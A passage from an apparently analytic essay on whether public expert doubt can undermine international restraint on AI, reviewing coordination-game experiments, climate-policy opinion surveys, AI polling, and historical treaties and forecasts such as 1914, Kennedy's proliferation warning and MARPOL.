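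Promises worked very well in the stag hunt, and equally well in all three versions. But in the prisoner's dilemma only about one sender in ten kept a promise to cooperate, so players in the stag hunt were not cooperating simply because they had promised to.

Promises were also much less effective when everyone knew that the sender had already chosen her action, as Farrell had suspected. Of the six groups that played in this order, two cooperated almost all the time, two soon cooperated very little, and two remained mixed. Charness's most cautious statistical test found no significant difference between these results and those without messages. A government's public promise may therefore do little to dispel the suspicion that it already has a secret programme.

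Charness also describes a 1992 experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross in which the threshold was 80 per cent. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs cooperated without messages, 53 per cent did when one player could send a message, and 90 per cent did when both could. Players who intended to play safe had no reason to lie in that game, because their payoff didn't depend on what the other player did. Clark, Kay and Sefton used payoffs that gave such players a reason to lie, and two-way messages then raised the share of cooperative choices only from 19 to 42 per cent. When Charness used the same payoffs with one-way written messages, both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs, so the form of the message or the participants may explain some of the difference.

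*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares the effects of sending messages and of seeing what a partner did in the previous round, in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Messages helped more than seeing past actions in games where players had reason to tell the truth, and less in games where they didn't.

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a version of Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game where, in theory, everyone arms if the players cannot communicate. Even in this game, letting the two players message each other reduced aggressive choices.

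### Disasters with known and unknown thresholds

Players can also become less willing to cooperate without losing trust in each other. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) asked groups to contribute money to prevent a disaster, which would strike if the total fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold, most groups raised enough, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation broke down when players were unsure of the threshold.

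In a simple assurance game, ten countries can each spend up to 20 on preventing a disaster that would cost each of them 30. If they need exactly 100 in total and the other nine have spent 90, the tenth can avoid a loss of 30 by spending 10. Everyone spending 10 is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone spending nothing, because no country can reach 100 alone.

If the required total is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, each unit that a country spends lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.3 to the country and 3 to all ten together, but it costs the country 1. Every country therefore does best by spending nothing, whatever it expects the others to spend, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is only 90 to 110, each unit spent within it lowers the chance of disaster by five points, which is worth 1.5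 to the country that spends it, and cooperation is an equilibrium again. With these numbers, the switch between the two outcomes happens when the range is 30 wide.

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for such a dividing line in the laboratory. Close to the line, behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty, as they had predicted. Promises were also less reliable when the threshold was unknown. Players then pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged, whereas groups' proposals, pledges and payments matched closely when the threshold was known.

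Limits on AI may be closer to the game with an unknown threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. Disagreement among experts about where that point lies could make restraint harder to sustain, even if none of them doubts the other side's good faith. Disagreement about how bad the result would be should matter less, as long as everyone expects it to be bad enough to make restraint worthwhile. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers may be able to learn about the danger as they approach it, whereas the players could not test where the threshold was.

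### A public message from an interested outsider

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, come closest to testing whether a public statement can cause a conflict. An outsider with known aims sent a public message to two players, who then each chose a hawkish or a dovish action. The payoffs had the form of Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game, with c as a player's private cost of being hawkish:

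| | The other player is dovish | The other player is hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| **This player is dovish** | 95 | 10 |
| **This player is hawkish** | 105 − c | 95 − c |

Each player's cost was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 95. About 79 per cent of players would have costs between 10 and 85, so they would do best by matching the other player. The earlier formula for the conflict game gives a cutoff of 47.5, so half of players should be hawkish in equilibrium.

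The 200 participants, in Mexico City, earned about $14 on average. In the first half of the experiment, 101 played without an outsider. Another 46 played in groups with a "peacemaker", who wanted both players to be dovish, and 53 with a "provocateur", who wanted Player 1 to be hawkish and Player 2 to be dovish. After seeing Player 1's cost, the outsider publicly named one of the two actions. The experimenters called the actions A and B to avoid loaded words.

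Players were hawkish 36.4 per cent of the time without an outsider, 18.5 per cent with a peacemaker and 33.8 per cent with a provocateur. The average for provocateurs does not show the effect of individual messages, so the next table gives the share of hawkish choices after each one, adjusted for players' costs. The experienced players had already played 13 rounds without an outsider.

| | New players | Experienced players |
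|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 36% | – |
| Dovish message from a peacemaker | 15% | 29% |
| Hawkish message from a peacemaker | 57% | 30% |
| Dovish message from a provocateur | 23% | 37% |
| Hawkish message from a provocateur | 46% | 49% |

Among new players, a provocateur's hawkish message made hawkish play about 10 percentage points more common than in games with no outsider, and a dovish message made it about 13 points less common. If the two players chose independently after seeing the message, both would be dovish in about 59 per cent of pairs after the dovish message and 29 per cent after the hawkish one.

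These messages gave the players no information about each other. Provocateurs sent hawkish messages about half the time, and whether they did so was not significantly related to Player 1's cost. Peacemakers sent dovish messages 91 per cent of the time. New players were somewhat less dovish after a dovish message from a provocateur than after one from a peacemaker, but the difference was not statistically significant.

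Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages worked as focal points, which each player followed because she expected the other to. The payoffs support this reading. A player should be hawkish when her cost is below 10 + 75q, where q is the chance that the other player is hawkish. After a provocateur's hawkish message, 46 per cent of choices were hawkish. Players who foresaw this should have been hawkish if their costs were below 44.5, and 47 per cent of players had costs that low. After a provocateur's dovish message, 23 per cent of choices were hawkish, and the best reply to that was for 29 per cent of players to be hawkish. The game has only one equilibrium, which predicts 50 per cent after a dovish message, well above both figures. Even so, people who followed the messages were responding sensibly to each other.

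Baliga and Sjöström's theory of outside provocation predicted that a dovish outsider couldn't calm this game. In the experiment, peacemakers nearly always sent the same message, as the theory predicts, yet hawkish play fell by half. The theory also implied that provocateurs would send hawkish messages only about 11 per cent of the time and would increase conflict even when they didn't send one. In the experiment, they increased conflict only when they sent a hawkish message, and their dovish messages offset that increase.

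The theory fit experienced players better. They responded to provocateurs' messages but not measurably to peacemakers'. A calming message may become less effective as players think further ahead. For example, a player who expects 15 per cent of others to be hawkish should be hawkish herself if she is among the 22 per cent with the lowest costs. If everybody works this out, the share who should be hawkish rises to 28 per cent, then to 33, and eventually to 50. The evidence on experienced players is limited, though, because they saw only about 14 hawkish messages from peacemakers and there was no equally experienced group without an outsider to compare them with.

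### Recommendations, random forecasts and mediators

Khan also ran two experiments on whether a third party's recommendation could provoke conflict. Players chose aggression more often in some treatments with a recommendation than in those without one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the recommendation, thought the peaceful action was safe, disliked unequal payoffs, or aimed for the best joint result. Evdokimov and Garfagnini also found that provocateurs had no significant effect on average. Khan's results suggest that provocation is less dependable than the strong response to individual messages in Mexico City might imply.

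John Duffy and Eric Fisher's 2005 experiment on sunspots tested the effect of announcements that everyone knew were arbitrary. Their laboratory market could settle at either a high or a low price, and before trading they publicly announced a randomly chosen forecast of which it would be. Prices followed the forecast when traders submitted their orders without seeing anyone else's, but did so less reliably when traders could watch bids and offers arrive. A baseless forecast about an AI agreement should likewise have less influence if governments can see what their rivals are doing before they commit.

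In a 2009 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, successive groups played a game like that of Van Huyck and colleagues, and each group left advice for the next. Good advice reliably led to high effort only when it was common knowledge, such as when the experimenter read it aloud to the whole group. Giving each player the same advice separately was not enough. This supports the earlier argument about publicity and suggests that reassurance, like doubt, has more effect when it reaches everyone at once.

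A neutral intermediary can make people more honest without making them more peaceful. In Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, two players divided a resource that would shrink if they fought, and each knew only her own strength. Some pairs sent messages directly to each other, while others sent them confidentially to a computer that either proposed a division or refused to mediate. In theory the computer should have brought more peace, because players could admit weakness to it without revealing it to their opponent. Players did admit weakness more often, but they did not reach peace more often. Casella and colleagues explain that even slightly dishonest messages make it worthwhile to reject some of the mediator's proposals. A mechanism that works in the best equilibrium can therefore fail when people depart from it slightly.

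### From students to governments

The most obvious difference between these experiments and international politics is the small payments, but it may not be the most important. Multiplying every payoff by a million leaves the threshold belief unchanged. Attitudes to risk also don't seem to explain the results. Dal Bó and colleagues gave some students chances of winning $35 for their points instead of money, a method designed to make people act as if they were neutral about risk. These students behaved much like the others. Still, someone with a few dollars at stake may follow an arbitrary message more readily than a government whose security is at stake.

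Governments also have more information than the players in Mexico City, who knew the range of possible costs and saw one message, with no others competing for their attention. A government with its own intelligence service should give less weight to a message that contains no evidence. But an expert's doubt may contain real evidence, which the laboratory messages did not. The measured effect could therefore overstate the influence of a pundit who repeats common opinion and understate that of a respected analyst with new information.

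It is harder to say how longer horizons change the result. Most experiments paired people with strangers for one round at a time, whereas the United States and China have dealt with each other for decades and are more like the fixed pairs that learned to cooperate. But no government has experience of agreeing to limits on superintelligence, and a rival's decisive lead could leave it no second chance, so new players may be the better guide. In the first six paid rounds of Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiment, 49 per cent of choices were hawkish after a provocateur's hawkish message, against 35 per cent without an outsider. In the next six rounds, the figures were 44 and 37 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

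Domestic politics probably makes hawkish messages more powerful than they are in the laboratory. A leader who ignores a public warning about a rival could lose office if it proves correct, whereas a student in an experiment answers to nobody for losing a round. The leader therefore has a reason to react to the warning even if her own advisers think it is wrong. Government decisions also pass through ministries and legislatures, which can slow a panic but also make it harder to reverse.

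Payoffs between real rivals also change over time. In *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025), players decided whether to keep the status quo or challenge a rival while their economic prospects declined, stayed constant or improved. Conflict was most common when prospects were declining and least common when they were improving. The researchers explain this with a model of psychological costs and reciprocity, and say that a survey on US–China relations supports its relevance outside the laboratory. The result suggests gloomy economic forecasts could affect the chances of an AI agreement even if they contain no information about the rival's intentions. However, the players' potential earnings really did decline, so the experiment doesn't show how players would respond to a mistaken forecast of decline.

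Most of these studies also have to infer players' expectations from their actions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) records expectations more directly. In each period, two language-model agents choose whether to attack, with or without a public log of messages, and the experimenters store each agent's private reasoning. This could help distinguish messages that change what an agent expects from those that only suggest an action. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice, and its behaviour is at best indirect evidence about governments.

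These games differ most from real debate over AI agreements in the messages players receive. The outsiders in Mexico City named an action, which players may have taken as a recommendation. An expert who doubts an AI agreement makes a prediction, often with reasons, and may want the agreement to succeed. In a closer test, researchers would give an observer some real information about the players, pay her for accurate forecasts, and show those forecasts to some pairs but not others. They would also let some players respond to the forecast before choosing.

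## Surveys of whether support depends on what others do

An expert's doubt can affect a government indirectly, through the people its leaders answer to, if those people support restraint only while a rival practises it. Political scientists have studied such conditional support mostly in climate policy, where a country pays for its own emission cuts but everybody benefits.

### Whether voters would act alone on climate change

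*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) used a conjoint survey, in which people choose between hypothetical agreements whose features vary at random. In results published in 2013, design changes that made an agreement look more effective and fairer raised American support from 29 to 47 per cent. Several changes together produced that gain, so it doesn't measure the effect of wider participation alone.

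Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, reanalysed Bechtel and Scheve's data from France, Germany, Britain and the United States. People preferred agreements with many members to agreements with few, by about the same margin whatever the cost to their household. But someone who prefers a broad agreement may still want their country to act without one. Tingley and Tomz therefore used a World Bank poll, conducted in 16 countries before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, to measure how many people held that view. Respondents were asked whether their country should limit its emissions if other countries reached an agreement, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if they didn't.

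The last two columns of this table add up the answers to show total support in each case:

| | Act whatever others do | Act only if others agree | Act only if others fail to agree | Support if others agree | Support if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 73% | 12% | 3% | 85% | 76% |
| China | 96% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Russia | 67% | 19% | 2% | 86% | 69% |
| Average of 16 countries | 86% | 8% | 3% | 94% | 89% |

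In every country, a large majority would still have supported action if the talks had failed. People may have found it awkward to deny a "responsibility" to act, but Tingley and Tomz found nearly the same pattern in a 2009 survey with more neutral wording. It asked people in 12 European countries and the United States whether to do as much as possible or only as much as others did. On average, 79 per cent chose as much as possible.

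Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans, recruited online, what their country should do in five situations, from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average score was 53 when other countries made no change, 64 when they made small cuts and over 70 when they made large ones. It didn't fall below 53 when other countries burned more. Between 70 and 86 per cent of respondents gave the same answer from one situation to the next.

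Tingley and Tomz conclude that Americans would match foreign cuts but not foreign pollution. This is only partly reassuring for someone worried about expert doubt. The average score was above 70 when other countries made large cuts and 53 when they made none, so a person who expected large cuts and then heard there would be none would still favour a modest cut, but a smaller one than before.

### When a few percentage points matter

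Several later studies also found that other countries' behaviour made little difference. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, for example, concluded in 2019 that countries' failures to keep their commitments were unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris Agreement on climate change. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) disagreed with this research in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*. In April 2019 they asked 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and Britain whether they approved of a national carbon tax. Half of the versions of the question, assigned at random, added that other major economies would introduce one too. Support was 53 per cent for a country acting alone and 59 per cent if others joined.

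The two sides disagree more about the importance of the effect than about its size. A six-point difference is close to the five-point average in the World Bank poll and smaller than the nine points among Americans. A difference of this size matters more for the carbon tax because support for acting alone was statistically indistinguishable from 50 per cent. A tax is a more definite sacrifice than "taking steps" against climate change, which may explain why fewer people favoured it.

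The studies also cover different events. A voter may like a tax more when other countries adopt it, yet keep supporting an existing agreement after some members fall short, perhaps because she never expected all of them to comply. An expert's doubt about whether a rival will join a treaty could therefore affect support more than doubt about whether the rival will comply with a treaty already in force.

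Bechtel and colleagues also told some respondents what "most experts" thought a carbon tax would achieve. Among those told that experts expected it to prevent most of the damage from climate change, support was 57 per cent for acting alone and 62 per cent if other countries joined. Among those told that experts expected it to prevent only a little, other countries' participation made almost no difference to support. Pessimism about whether a policy works can apparently cancel the extra support that comes from having partners. In the terms used earlier, the experts' message was about payoffs, since it included no prediction that anyone would cheat.

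Fairness seems to matter as well. In a second experiment, which included the United States, people chose between scenarios that varied household costs at home and in other major economies. Very high costs at home reduced support by 25 percentage points when costs abroad were very low, and by 21 when costs abroad were also very high. People especially favoured scenarios in which the two costs matched exactly. They were somewhat more willing to bear a heavy cost when other countries did too, but most of their dislike of it remained.

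A government that promises to act only if others do may not get this benefit. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges raised support for ambitious policies abroad. This is a problem for an assurance game, where the natural promise is conditional.

### Guessing what other people would do

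People may also be wrong about how willing others are to cooperate. For the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 per cent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country.

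Each extra percentage point in a person's guess of how many others were willing to contribute went with a 0.46-point rise in the chance that she was willing herself. If the guess causes the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points, and a pessimistic forecast that lowered the average guess from 43 to 20 per cent would reduce willingness from 69 to about 58 per cent, still far above the forecast.

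Either of two different forecasts can come true, as in the earlier example of 100 countries, only if willingness changes as much as expectations do from one forecast to the other. In this poll, willingness changes less than half as much on average. The response could still be steeper over some range, for instance if many people would contribute once they expected a majority to join them.

People's guesses about whether others are willing to pay may not cause their own willingness, because people tend to assume that others resemble them. Mildenberger and Tingley, in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, found this tendency in national surveys of Americans and Chinese in 2014 and 2015. In both countries, people who agreed with a statement about climate change gave higher estimates of how many others agreed than people who disagreed did. Someone who is willing to pay may guess that others are willing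 too, and the correlation would appear even if nobody cared what others did.

Experiments that change people's guesses about others are a better test. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one, 37 per cent said they would donate 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 per cent did so when given the chance. Participants guessed that 34 per cent were willing to donate and that 23 per cent had donated. In two others, the researchers told some participants that 68 per cent of people were willing to donate. Those participants said they were more willing themselves, but there was no obvious effect on how many gave money.

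Tiede warns that the comparison between what people say and what they donate is limited, and that people with more time and a choice of charity might have given more. Even so, his results give less reason to expect a 12-point gain in actual contributions. They also suggest that surveys could overstate the harm done by pessimism, if people who say they would withdraw their support wouldn't have done much anyway.

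### American and Chinese expectations of each other

Mildenberger and Tingley also studied an agreement between the two countries that matter most for AI. In November 2014 the United States and China announced voluntary climate goals. The following March, Mildenberger and Tingley put the same questions to a national sample of Americans and to 1,054 scholars of international relations:

| | The United States will meet its goals | China will meet its goals |
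|---|---|---|
| American public | 64% | 47% |
| International relations scholars | 48% | 37% |

The scholars were more pessimistic than the public about both countries, and the gap was wider for the scholars' own country. These figures are shares of people who expected compliance, so they can't be compared directly with a threshold belief. If everyone in a group saw a 49 per cent chance of Chinese compliance, the share expecting it might be zero.

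The Americans also thought that Chinese citizens would doubt American compliance more than Chinese compliance. A government whose voters think this way may have trouble persuading them that its restraint will reassure the rival. People who thought the United States would miss its goals also misjudged other Americans, guessing that only 40 per cent expected it to succeed, when 64 per cent did.

In an experiment within this survey, some Americans read that 98 per cent of Chinese people believed global warming was happening, the true figure from a recent poll. Their support for the agreement rose by 0.35 points on the researchers' scale, a small but statistically significant change. Mildenberger and Tingley attribute nearly 40 per cent of the effect to higher estimates of how many Chinese people expected China to comply, although the figures they give, 0.09 out of 0.35, work out to about a quarter.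 This indirect effect is less certain than the overall result because the researchers randomly assigned the information but not the resulting beliefs.

This is some of the best evidence that news about a rival can change support for an agreement with it. But the news was favourable and came from a poll. People responded unevenly to foreign cuts and foreign pollution, so a discouraging prediction from an expert might have a larger effect or none.

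### What polls on AI have asked

Many Americans want both international oversight of AI and a national lead in it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, respondents most often answered "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose one of the options picked a multinational or a public-private partnership.

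Fear of China did not seem to turn people against international management. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14 per cent, but had no significant effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Respondents weren't told which countries would belong to that partnership, and many may have imagined one made up of allies.

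Americans are much more doubtful when a question mentions Chinese compliance. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74 per cent did not trust China's ruling party to keep an international agreement limiting AI, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 82 per cent of Republicans. After respondents considered that China might lead the world in AI, 33 per cent wanted policies for the fastest possible American development, 14 points more than before. The increase fits the theory, but the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without the prompt, and the prompt was about losing a race rather than cheating on a treaty.

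Distrust of China also seems stronger on AI than on other technologies. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 Americans, 10 per cent thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 39 per cent thought they should share medical research. Yet 35 per cent wanted a closer relationship with China, and 15 per cent wanted a more distant one.

Many Americans also think their country is behind in AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in late June, three times as many said China was more advanced as said the United States was, though many were unsure. In the models of leaders and followers discussed earlier, a state that is behind may see racing as its only chance. Voters who believe their country is behind could therefore press for faster development even if their government knows it is ahead.

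Support for a domestic slowdown depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. But when the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66 per cent chose the standards and 21 per cent chose the ban (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). An agreement that required a complete halt might therefore have less support than the first poll suggests.

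The Future of Life Institute also found that a majority expected superhuman AI to be developed. Many people must therefore have supported the pause while doubting that anyone would stop the technology, so pessimism about the outcome doesn't always stop people from supporting restraint. The poll closest to a question about an arms agreement is *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland, 2025), which found that majorities of both parties favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

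None of these results compares support for an AI treaty that China joins with support for one it rejects, and all of them come from Americans. The Chinese answers on climate change were almost entirely unconditional, but they are weak evidence about AI. A country loses money if it cuts emissions alone, but it might also lose its security if it holds back alone on AI, so its citizens have more reason to insist that the rival hold back too.

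### A direct test of expert doubt

None of these studies directly tests what happens when an expert publicly doubts that a rival will keep an AI agreement. The experts in the carbon tax experiment commented on the policy's benefits, and the Americans who learned about Chinese opinion saw encouraging poll results.

In a direct test, researchers would describe the same AI treaty, with China as a member, to all respondents and randomly assign each one to one of four groups. One group would read only the description. Each of the other three would also read a different expert warning, either that China will cheat, that inspectors would miss cheating, or that an AI race would be more dangerous than governments think. Before asking about support, the researchers would ask respondents how likely China was to comply, how bad it would be for the United States to show restraint alone, and what Chinese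 leaders expected the United States to do. The theory predicts that the warnings about cheating and inspections will reduce support for restraint and that the warning about danger will raise it.

Respondents who start out very confident or very doubtful should change their minds least, so the researchers would need to measure their confidence before the warning. Half of each group could then read a reply from another expert, which would show how long the effect survived an argument. A parallel survey in China would test whether each public reacted to doubts about the other. If support was near 50 per cent, detecting a six-point effect would take about 1,100 people in each group, and a three-point effect about 4,400. (These figures assume an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.)

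Such a survey would still measure only voters' reactions. The researchers could give the same materials to legislators, officials and their advisers. This would produce fewer responses, but from people more directly involved in the decision.

### From voters to governments

Governments sometimes insist on conditions that their voters would waive. In 1997 the US Senate resolved that the country should not sign a climate agreement unless it also committed developing countries to limits. Tingley and Tomz report that in nine surveys between 2002 and 2013, around 80 per cent of Americans with an opinion wanted to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did. The surveys came after the vote, but the Senate could have been following the public only if opinion changed enormously in between. Senators may have listened more to industries that would bear the costs, or judged that voters would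 object once they saw how much the cuts would cost them.

Leaders may also misjudge what voters want. In *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, Ximeng Fang and colleagues report a survey of 191 attendees of the 2024 assembly. On average, they thought that 37 per cent of people worldwide would give 1 per cent of their income to climate action, when the true figure was 69 per cent. According to the University of Oxford (2025), the attendees included politicians and at least 24 active negotiators. An expert who calls a treaty politically impossible could therefore reinforce a mistake that officials already make, even if no voter hears the remark.

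Doubts about cooperation on AI may influence policy more directly through advisers than through voters. Much of the evidence on a rival's programme is secret, so the public has little chance to judge it. The scholars' low expectations of the 2014 climate goals show that specialists can be more pessimistic than the public about an agreement, but not that specialists are wrong or that officials take their advice.

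Public opinion can also strengthen an agreement by making the threat of punishment credible. Tingley and Tomz found little enthusiasm for answering foreign pollution with more pollution, but substantial support for economic sanctions against polluters, especially those breaking a treaty. In the earlier example with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0, sanctions that cut the payoff for racing alone from 7 to 5 would lower the threshold belief from 57 to 44 per cent. If racing alone were worth 12, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, sanctions that cut the cheater's payoff by 5 would turn it back into an assurance game. Voters who are ready to punish cheating could therefore help a government maintain its restraint after an expert has raised doubts, provided that the rival expects them to follow through and that sanctions would take effect before the rival's lead became decisive.

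## What earlier treaties and forecasts show

Governments' records show what states did when real treaties and wars were at stake, whereas players in a laboratory can't refuse the game they are given and survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. But the records can't show how a crisis would have gone if the forecast had been different.

Houghton (2009), in *The Role Of Self-Fulfilling And Self-Negating Prophecies In International Relations*, notes that ideas about the social world help to create it, unlike theories in the natural sciences. He discusses the theory of the democratic peace. If leaders believe that democracies don't fight each other, two democracies have less reason to arm against one another, and the theory becomes truer. He also discusses Samuel Huntington's prediction of a clash of civilisations. Governments that believed it might treat each other as enemies, which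 would help fulfil it, or might try to prove it wrong. Iran's president Mohammad Khatami proposed a "dialogue among civilisations" in reply, and the United Nations named 2001 the Year of Dialogue among Civilisations.

### The war that many people expected

The belief before 1914 that a European war was inevitable is the usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In December 1912 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser that he thought war was unavoidable, and the sooner the better. Russia was due to finish enlarging its army in about 1917, so he expected Germany's chances to get worse each year.

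A forecast of this kind makes a state fight by changing what it expects from waiting. Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to a government, a war now is worth 4, and a war in three years, against a stronger enemy, is worth 1. If q is the probability that war will come anyway, the expected value of waiting is 10(1 − q) + q, which exceeds the 4 from fighting now only if q is below two-thirds. The government therefore waits if it sees an even chance of a later war, but attacks if it puts the chance at 80 per cent. An enemy that knows this has reason to prepare for an attack, and its preparations make war look even more likely.

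Historians disagree about whether this happened. Wolfgang Mommsen argued in 1981 that talk of inevitable war had spread widely in Germany in the decade before 1914, and he treated it as a significant factor. Fritz Fischer had blamed German leaders' ambitions. If he was right, Germany was closer to a hawk in the conflict game, and the belief that war was inevitable was mostly an excuse. In 2007 Holger Afflerbach argued, contrary to Mommsen, that many Europeans thought a great war improbable because diplomats had settled one crisis after another, and that this confidence encouraged governments to take risks in July 1914.

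If Afflerbach is right, optimism helped cause the war. Each government may have expected the others to back down, as in a game of chicken. Both accounts can be true of different people, since a general who expected war and a minister who expected a bluff to succeed could favour the same ultimatum. Moltke's remark shows that the forecast gave one powerful man an argument for war, though he might have favoured war anyway.

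### A warning of many new nuclear states

In March 1963 John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven. China had joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France; India had tested a device; and most analysts believe Israel had weapons too. There are nine nuclear powers today.

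Kennedy warned that nuclear weapons might spread unless his government's efforts succeeded. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which the Americans, British and Soviets signed that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. This looks like a self-defeating forecast, but it is hard to establish how much the warning contributed, because there were other reasons for a treaty. Ireland had proposed one in 1958, and the UN General Assembly had endorsed the idea in 1961. China's first test, in October 1964, alarmed Washington more than any prediction could have. The Soviet Union's main aim was to prevent West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

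The forecast may also have been wrong from the start. Forecasters in the 1960s tended to count countries that could build a bomb, but Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders have ever wanted one. If so, many of the countries they counted would have abstained without a treaty. Sweden is a less clear case, because it had the means and a research programme and debated building a bomb for years before giving up the idea in the 1960s.

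Kennedy's warning could also have made matters worse, because a government that expected its neighbours to build bombs had more reason to build its own. The undecided countries were in something close to an assurance game. It probably helped that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and had five years to negotiate. Moltke's forecast included no such joint remedy for the general staffs, and it implied that whoever waited would lose. A pessimistic warning about AI could resemble Kennedy's if both sides still have time to build inspections, or Moltke's if the warning is that the rival will soon be too far ahead to catch.

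### Treaties that make joining safe

A treaty can directly shift expectations by changing what a state risks if it trusts the others. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft*, argues that treaties are meant to change incentives so that cooperation is in countries' interest, and that only a few, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, have done so. He calls one group "tipping treaties", meaning that once enough countries have joined, the rest do better by joining too.

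Rules on oil pollution from ships show how the choice of rule can create a tipping point. A 1954 convention limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where violations were hard to detect. The MARPOL convention of the 1970s instead required tankers to have certain equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water, which port officials can check quickly. Ports could turn away ships that lacked it. A shipowner who could still use most ports might ignore the rule, but each country that joined closed more ports to ships without the equipment. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a January 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, Barrett and his co-authors say that over 99 per cent of oil now travels according to MARPOL specifications.

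Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 stopped trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so outsiders lost more as membership grew. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) points to similar provisions in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste, and says they are meant to attract members and to stop outsiders from benefiting without contributing.

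Both treaties also had a minimum-participation clause. MARPOL would take effect only when 15 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of global consumption of the substances it controlled.

A small example shows the combined effect of trade measures and a ratification threshold. Ten countries are considering a treaty that costs each member 4.5. Each member's cuts are worth 1 to every country, including itself. Without trade measures, joining leaves a country 3.5 worse off whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose each member's trade ban costs every outsider 1. An outsider's losses from the bans then cancel its gains from the members' cuts, leaving it with 0. The last column adds a clause under which the treaty binds nobody until five countries have ratified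 it.

| Other countries that join | Stay out | Join, no clause | Join, clause of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The trade bans turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a country thinks the other nine are all equally likely to join, it should join when that probability is above about 39 per cent. A pessimistic expert could therefore stop the treaty by convincing countries that the probability is only 30 per cent. With the minimum-membership clause, a country never loses by ratifying and gains whenever at least four others ratify, so the expert's forecast no longer gives it a reason to stay out. The minimum has to be high enough, however, because each member would get −1.5 if the treaty took effect with only three.

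The same device helps two rivals with the earlier payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0. If limits on AI bind neither state until both have ratified, a state that ratifies alone goes on racing and gets 4, the same as if it had refused. Suppose ratifying also reduces a state's payoff by 0.5 for domestic political reasons. Ratifying is then worthwhile if the state thinks there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that its rival will ratify, compared with 57 per cent for restraint without the clause. Once the treaty is in force, the original payoffs and threshold apply again, so the clause protects the treaty against doubts about who will join but not against doubts about cheating.

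A demanding entry-into-force clause also lets any one of the required states block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later it still hasn't.

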